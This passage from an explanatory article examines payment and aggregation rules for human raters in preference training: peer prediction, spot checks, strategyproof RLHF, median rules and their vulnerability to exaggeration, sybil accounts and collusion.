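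Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it while everyone else is honest. But it is also an equilibrium for every rater to call every answer safe, and each then scores 0.95, while honest raters average 0.81. The platform also needs to know in advance how common faults are and how accurate its raters are, or it can't work out what each report predicts.

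Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the reward for always giving the same answer, and their rule doesn't require that knowledge. It applies to questions with two possible answers. The platform pays two raters for agreeing on a comparison, then subtracts the agreement it would expect from their answers to other, unrelated comparisons. For raters $i$ and $j$, the reward is

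$$R = A - \left[f_i f_j + (1-f_i)(1-f_j)\right]$$

where $A$ is 1 if they agree on this comparison and 0 if they don't, and $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the shares of their other comparisons on which each chose the first answer. Those other comparisons must not overlap.

The table shows the average reward when each of the two answers is the better one half the time:

| What both raters do | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement expected from their other answers | Reward |
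|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read carefully and are right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always choose the first answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two careful raters agree when both are right (0.64) or both are wrong (0.04), which gives 0.68.

The rule also helps a rater who has noticed a rare fault. In its simplest version, the platform compares each report with two others. It adds a point if the report matches another rater's report on the same answer and subtracts a point if it matches a report on an unrelated answer. A report of a fault matches the same-answer report 38% of the time and the unrelated one 26% of the time, for an average net gain of 0.12 points. If the rater calls the answer safe instead, the match rates are 62% and 74%, for an average net loss of 0.12 points.

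Rewards shrink when one label is much rarer than the other. If raters are right with probability $p$ and a share $\pi$ of items belong to one class, honest raters earn $2(2p-1)^2\pi(1-\pi)$ on average. (The shortened formula in Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof omits the 2.) If 90% of answers are safe and raters are right 80% of the time, this comes to 0.065, so the platform would have to pay nearly three times as much per point to match the incentive when both classes are equally common. The platform also needs at least two raters for each comparison it scores, whereas preference training usually uses one.

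### When everyone takes the same shortcut

The last row of the table shows the rule's main weakness. If each answer is equally likely to be the longer one, raters who always pick the longer answer split their choices evenly and agree with each other every time. They earn 0.50 without reading anything, which is nearly three times what the careful raters earn and at least as much as raters who were always right would earn.

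Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is the best-paid equilibrium, but they assumed that a rater who makes no effort can only guess, and that raters can't collude because they don't know whom the platform will compare them with. The first assumption fails if raters simply choose the longer answer. Everyone can see which answer is longer, so raters can agree without effort or collusion. Consulting the same chatbot would have much the same effect.

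Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that a cleverer formula would not solve the problem. They considered every rule that pays people only on the basis of their reports and works without advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. Their main example was students marking one another's essays, who can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. Because payment depends only on the reports, a superficial feature that produces the same pattern of agreement as careful reading must earn the same pay, and reporting it saves the effort of reading. For every such rule, therefore, there are situations in which all the raters would be better off taking the shortcut together.

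It is less clear whether people actually rate honestly under such rules. According to Gao and colleagues, participants reported honestly in several peer prediction experiments but settled on uninformative answers in another.

### Checking a sample instead

The platform can avoid this problem by having a trusted evaluator judge some of the same items, but these checks are expensive. Using peer prediction on the other items does not reduce the number of checks needed, at least under the rules Gao and colleagues examined. They proved that paying a flat rate for unchecked items, and a reward for matching the trusted evaluator on checked ones, never takes more checks than those rules and can take fewer.

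If the platform checks each item with probability $q$, careful work pays when

$$q \times (\text{reward for honest work} - \text{reward for the shortcut}) \geq \text{cost of effort}$$

where both rewards are averages for a checked item. Suppose that reading a comparison carefully costs a rater 30 cents' worth of effort, and that the trusted evaluator is always right. The platform scores a checked item by whether the rater matches the evaluator, minus whether two unrelated judgements of theirs match, and pays $10 per point. An 80% accurate rater averages 0.3 points, or $3. Someone who picks the longer answer averages nothing, if length is unrelated to quality. Checking 10% of the comparisons is then enough to make careful reading worthwhile, whatever the other raters do.

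If the platform replaced the flat payment with Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward, also at $10 per point, raters who all chose the longer answer would earn $5 for every unchecked comparison, while honest raters would earn $1.80. The platform would have to check 56% of the comparisons before honest raters as a group earned more. Smaller peer payments would reduce this figure, but never below 10%. Peer prediction rewards raters for doing what the others do, so when the others take a shortcut, the checks have to outweigh both that reward and the effort the shortcut saves.

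The proof covers only the number of checks, not the size of the payments. That makes sense for grades or points on a website, but less so for wages. At $100 per point, the platform in the example could check 1% of comparisons, but one unlucky answer could cost a rater $100. Dasgupta and Ghosh thought that random checking alone would waste too much effort at the scale it required, and they may be right about large labelling projects. Gao and colleagues' result shows only that adding peer prediction would not reduce the number of checks needed to guarantee that honesty pays best.

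Gao and colleagues report that they used the simpler scheme for peer grading over three years of a large class and that it worked well. One advantage over gold questions is that the evaluator can judge an item after the raters have finished, so colluding raters have no fixed set of test questions to recognise.

Spot checks can't make raters do their own reading if a shortcut is just as accurate. If a chatbot picks the better answer 80% of the time, a rater who copies it earns as much as one who works carefully and is right 80% of the time. On questions of taste, paying raters to match a trusted evaluator rewards them for guessing the evaluator's opinion instead of giving their own. Spot checks are therefore best suited to questions with a right answer, such as whether a summary contradicts its source.

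### Raters who want to change the model

A rater who cares about the model's behaviour has a reason to lie even if the pay is fair. Some researchers have designed payments for this problem too, often based on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves scheme from auction theory, which charges people for the harm their reports do to others. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) say such payments are often impractical. They ask instead whether a developer can combine the labels in a way that is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting.

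In their simplest example, there are two possible answers and two raters, the first of whom values only brevity and the second only warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. A is worth 1 in total to the two raters and B is worth 0.75, so a method that maximises the total chooses A. But the first rater can label comparisons as if they disliked warmth as much as they liked brevity. A then appears to be worth 0 to the first rater and 0.5 in total, while B's total is still 0.75, so the method chooses B, which the first rater prefers.

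A single dishonest rater can do far more damage than this. Suppose nine raters care mildly about accuracy, and answer A is very accurate. Answer B is useless to them but has a trace of something the tenth rater likes. It also contains a great many emoji, which none of the ten cares about. The tenth rater pretends to want emoji as much as the other nine together want accuracy, and the method chooses B. The group loses almost all the value it would have had from A, while one person gains a tiny amount.

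Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that this can happen with a published method called Pessimistic Social Welfare. They also showed that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to satisfy the least satisfied rater as much as possible, but did not measure how much damage they could do. Both examples assume that the method has learned each rater's reported preferences perfectly. The second is a worst case, built so that a false preference exactly offsets everyone else's mild ones, so it doesn't predict how one liar would affect a typical model. The experiments on feedback poisoning are better evidence of that effect.

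### What strategyproofness costs

Making a method fully strategyproof can greatly reduce the value of the model it produces. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with $k$ raters, any such method can produce a model worth only $1/k$ as much to the group as the best one. With 40 raters, about the number who worked on InstructGPT, that is 2.5% of the best model's value. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the rule for combining preferences.

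The proof turns the training problem into an election in which the possible answers are the candidates and the raters are the voters. A rater values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing. If no rater can gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying in the corresponding election. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, shows that if a voting rule can elect at least three different candidates and nobody can ever gain by misreporting, it must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets their first choice.

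Suppose the other 39 raters all prefer the answer that the dictator ranks second, and place almost no value on the dictator's favourite. The dictator's favourite is then worth about 1 in total, and the other answer nearly 40. The method could avoid having a dictator by only choosing between two fixed answers, but it would then do even worse whenever everyone wanted a third.

Choosing the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of the 40 raters has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. A random dictator never picks that second choice, because it is nobody's favourite, even though it is worth 39.6 to the group and any one rater's favourite is worth only about 1.

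### The median rule

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the kinds of preferences and models they consider. They assume that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as brevity and warmth. Their method estimates each rater's weights from that rater's labels alone and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for errors in the estimates, it then chooses the model that would do best under the least favourable plausible medians.

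Raters gain nothing by exaggerating if a scheme uses the median of their weights. Suppose five raters give brevity weights of −2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The mean is 1.6 and the median is 2. If the first rater claims a weight of −100, the mean falls to −18 but the median remains 2. The first rater can move the median only by claiming a weight above 2, which would make the answers shorter when they want them longer.

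This argument works for several features only if the model can adjust each one without affecting the others. Features often conflict. For example, an answer that covers more points is usually longer. A rater might then gain by misreporting one preference to influence another, as in the example with brevity and warmth.

The method is also only approximately strategyproof, because it estimates the weights from a limited number of labels. If the labels cover the relevant kinds of answer well, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels from each rater. Four times as many labels per rater would halve this limit. The method therefore suits a small team of paid raters better than the public. The average Arena visitor, for example, has cast far too few votes for anyone to estimate their weights on many features.

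Using the median can also override the strong preferences of a minority. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3, the median is 1 but the mean is −0.6, so the median rule would include the feature even though the group as a whole would be better off without it. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee that the model approaches the best one as more people take part relies on the median approaching the mean. That assumption is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around their average, but in this example, adding raters in the same proportions would never close the gap.

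The median protects against one person's exaggeration only if each account belongs to a different person. In the example with five raters, the one who gave −2 could open four more accounts and submit the same weight from each. Five of the nine accounts would then report −2, which would become the median. Even one extra account would lower the median from 2 to 1.5. A developer would therefore need protection against such sybil attacks before relying on the median rule.

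Separate people could also trade support. One rater might care a lot about brevity and slightly dislike warmth, while another cares a lot about warmth and slightly dislikes brevity. If each supports the other's main concern, they may get both features and both be better off. Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition of strategyproofness covers only raters who act alone.

### When labels work like votes

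Ordinary preference labels leave less room for exaggeration than these examples suggest, because a rater can't write down a weight of −100. In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that whether raters can manipulate ordinary RLHF depends on how they turn their preferences into choices.

If raters choose partly at random, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a rater can always gain influence by exaggerating. An honest rater whose reward gap between A and B is 0.80 will pick A 69% of the time. If that rater supplies a tenth of the labels and picks A every time instead, the trained model's probability of choosing A rises by about 3 percentage points. No particular lie is best, because claiming an even stronger preference always gains the rater slightly more influence.

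But if raters always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly, they cannot exaggerate, because each label is just a vote for one side. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that ordinary RLHF is then strategyproof, meaning that voting for the answer they like less can only hurt the rater. So the most that a rater can gain by exaggerating is the difference between a hesitant choice and a firm one, which is small if most raters already have clear preferences.

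This result depends on strong conditions. Each person's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, and the model must face the same mix of questions in use as in training. The trained model must also reflect the split in the votes instead of always choosing the winner. Real RLHF can favor the majority's choice by more than its share of the votes, which brings it closer to the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues showed can be manipulated.

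If each rater also supplies the same share of the labels on every question, the trained model behaves on average like a random dictatorship, answering each question as if it had picked a rater at random and followed their choice. In the worst case, this loses nearly all the possible value, for example when a few people strongly prefer one answer and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the loss using real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. On all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible value, because the extreme divisions of the worst case did not arise. Still, it would have left some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot dataset worse off than a model that chose at random. These results come from estimated preferences, so they don't show how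 people would behave if they were trying to influence a model.

A random dictatorship is strategyproof only if the developer sets each rater's weight without looking at their reports. If weights depended on a reputation score based on agreement with other raters, a rater could gain influence by reporting what the others were likely to say. Weights set beforehand by an entrance test would not have this problem.

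Hao and Duan took the opposite approach in a 2024 paper, using changing weights to encourage honesty. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Hao and Duan's method takes a weighted average of raters' feedback as it arrives, and adjusts the weights over time to identify the most accurate rater and reward truthful reports. It assumes that raters want to influence the system's estimate of people's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues think it more realistic that raters care about how the final model behaves. Such a rater might accept a less accurate estimate if it produced a model they liked better.
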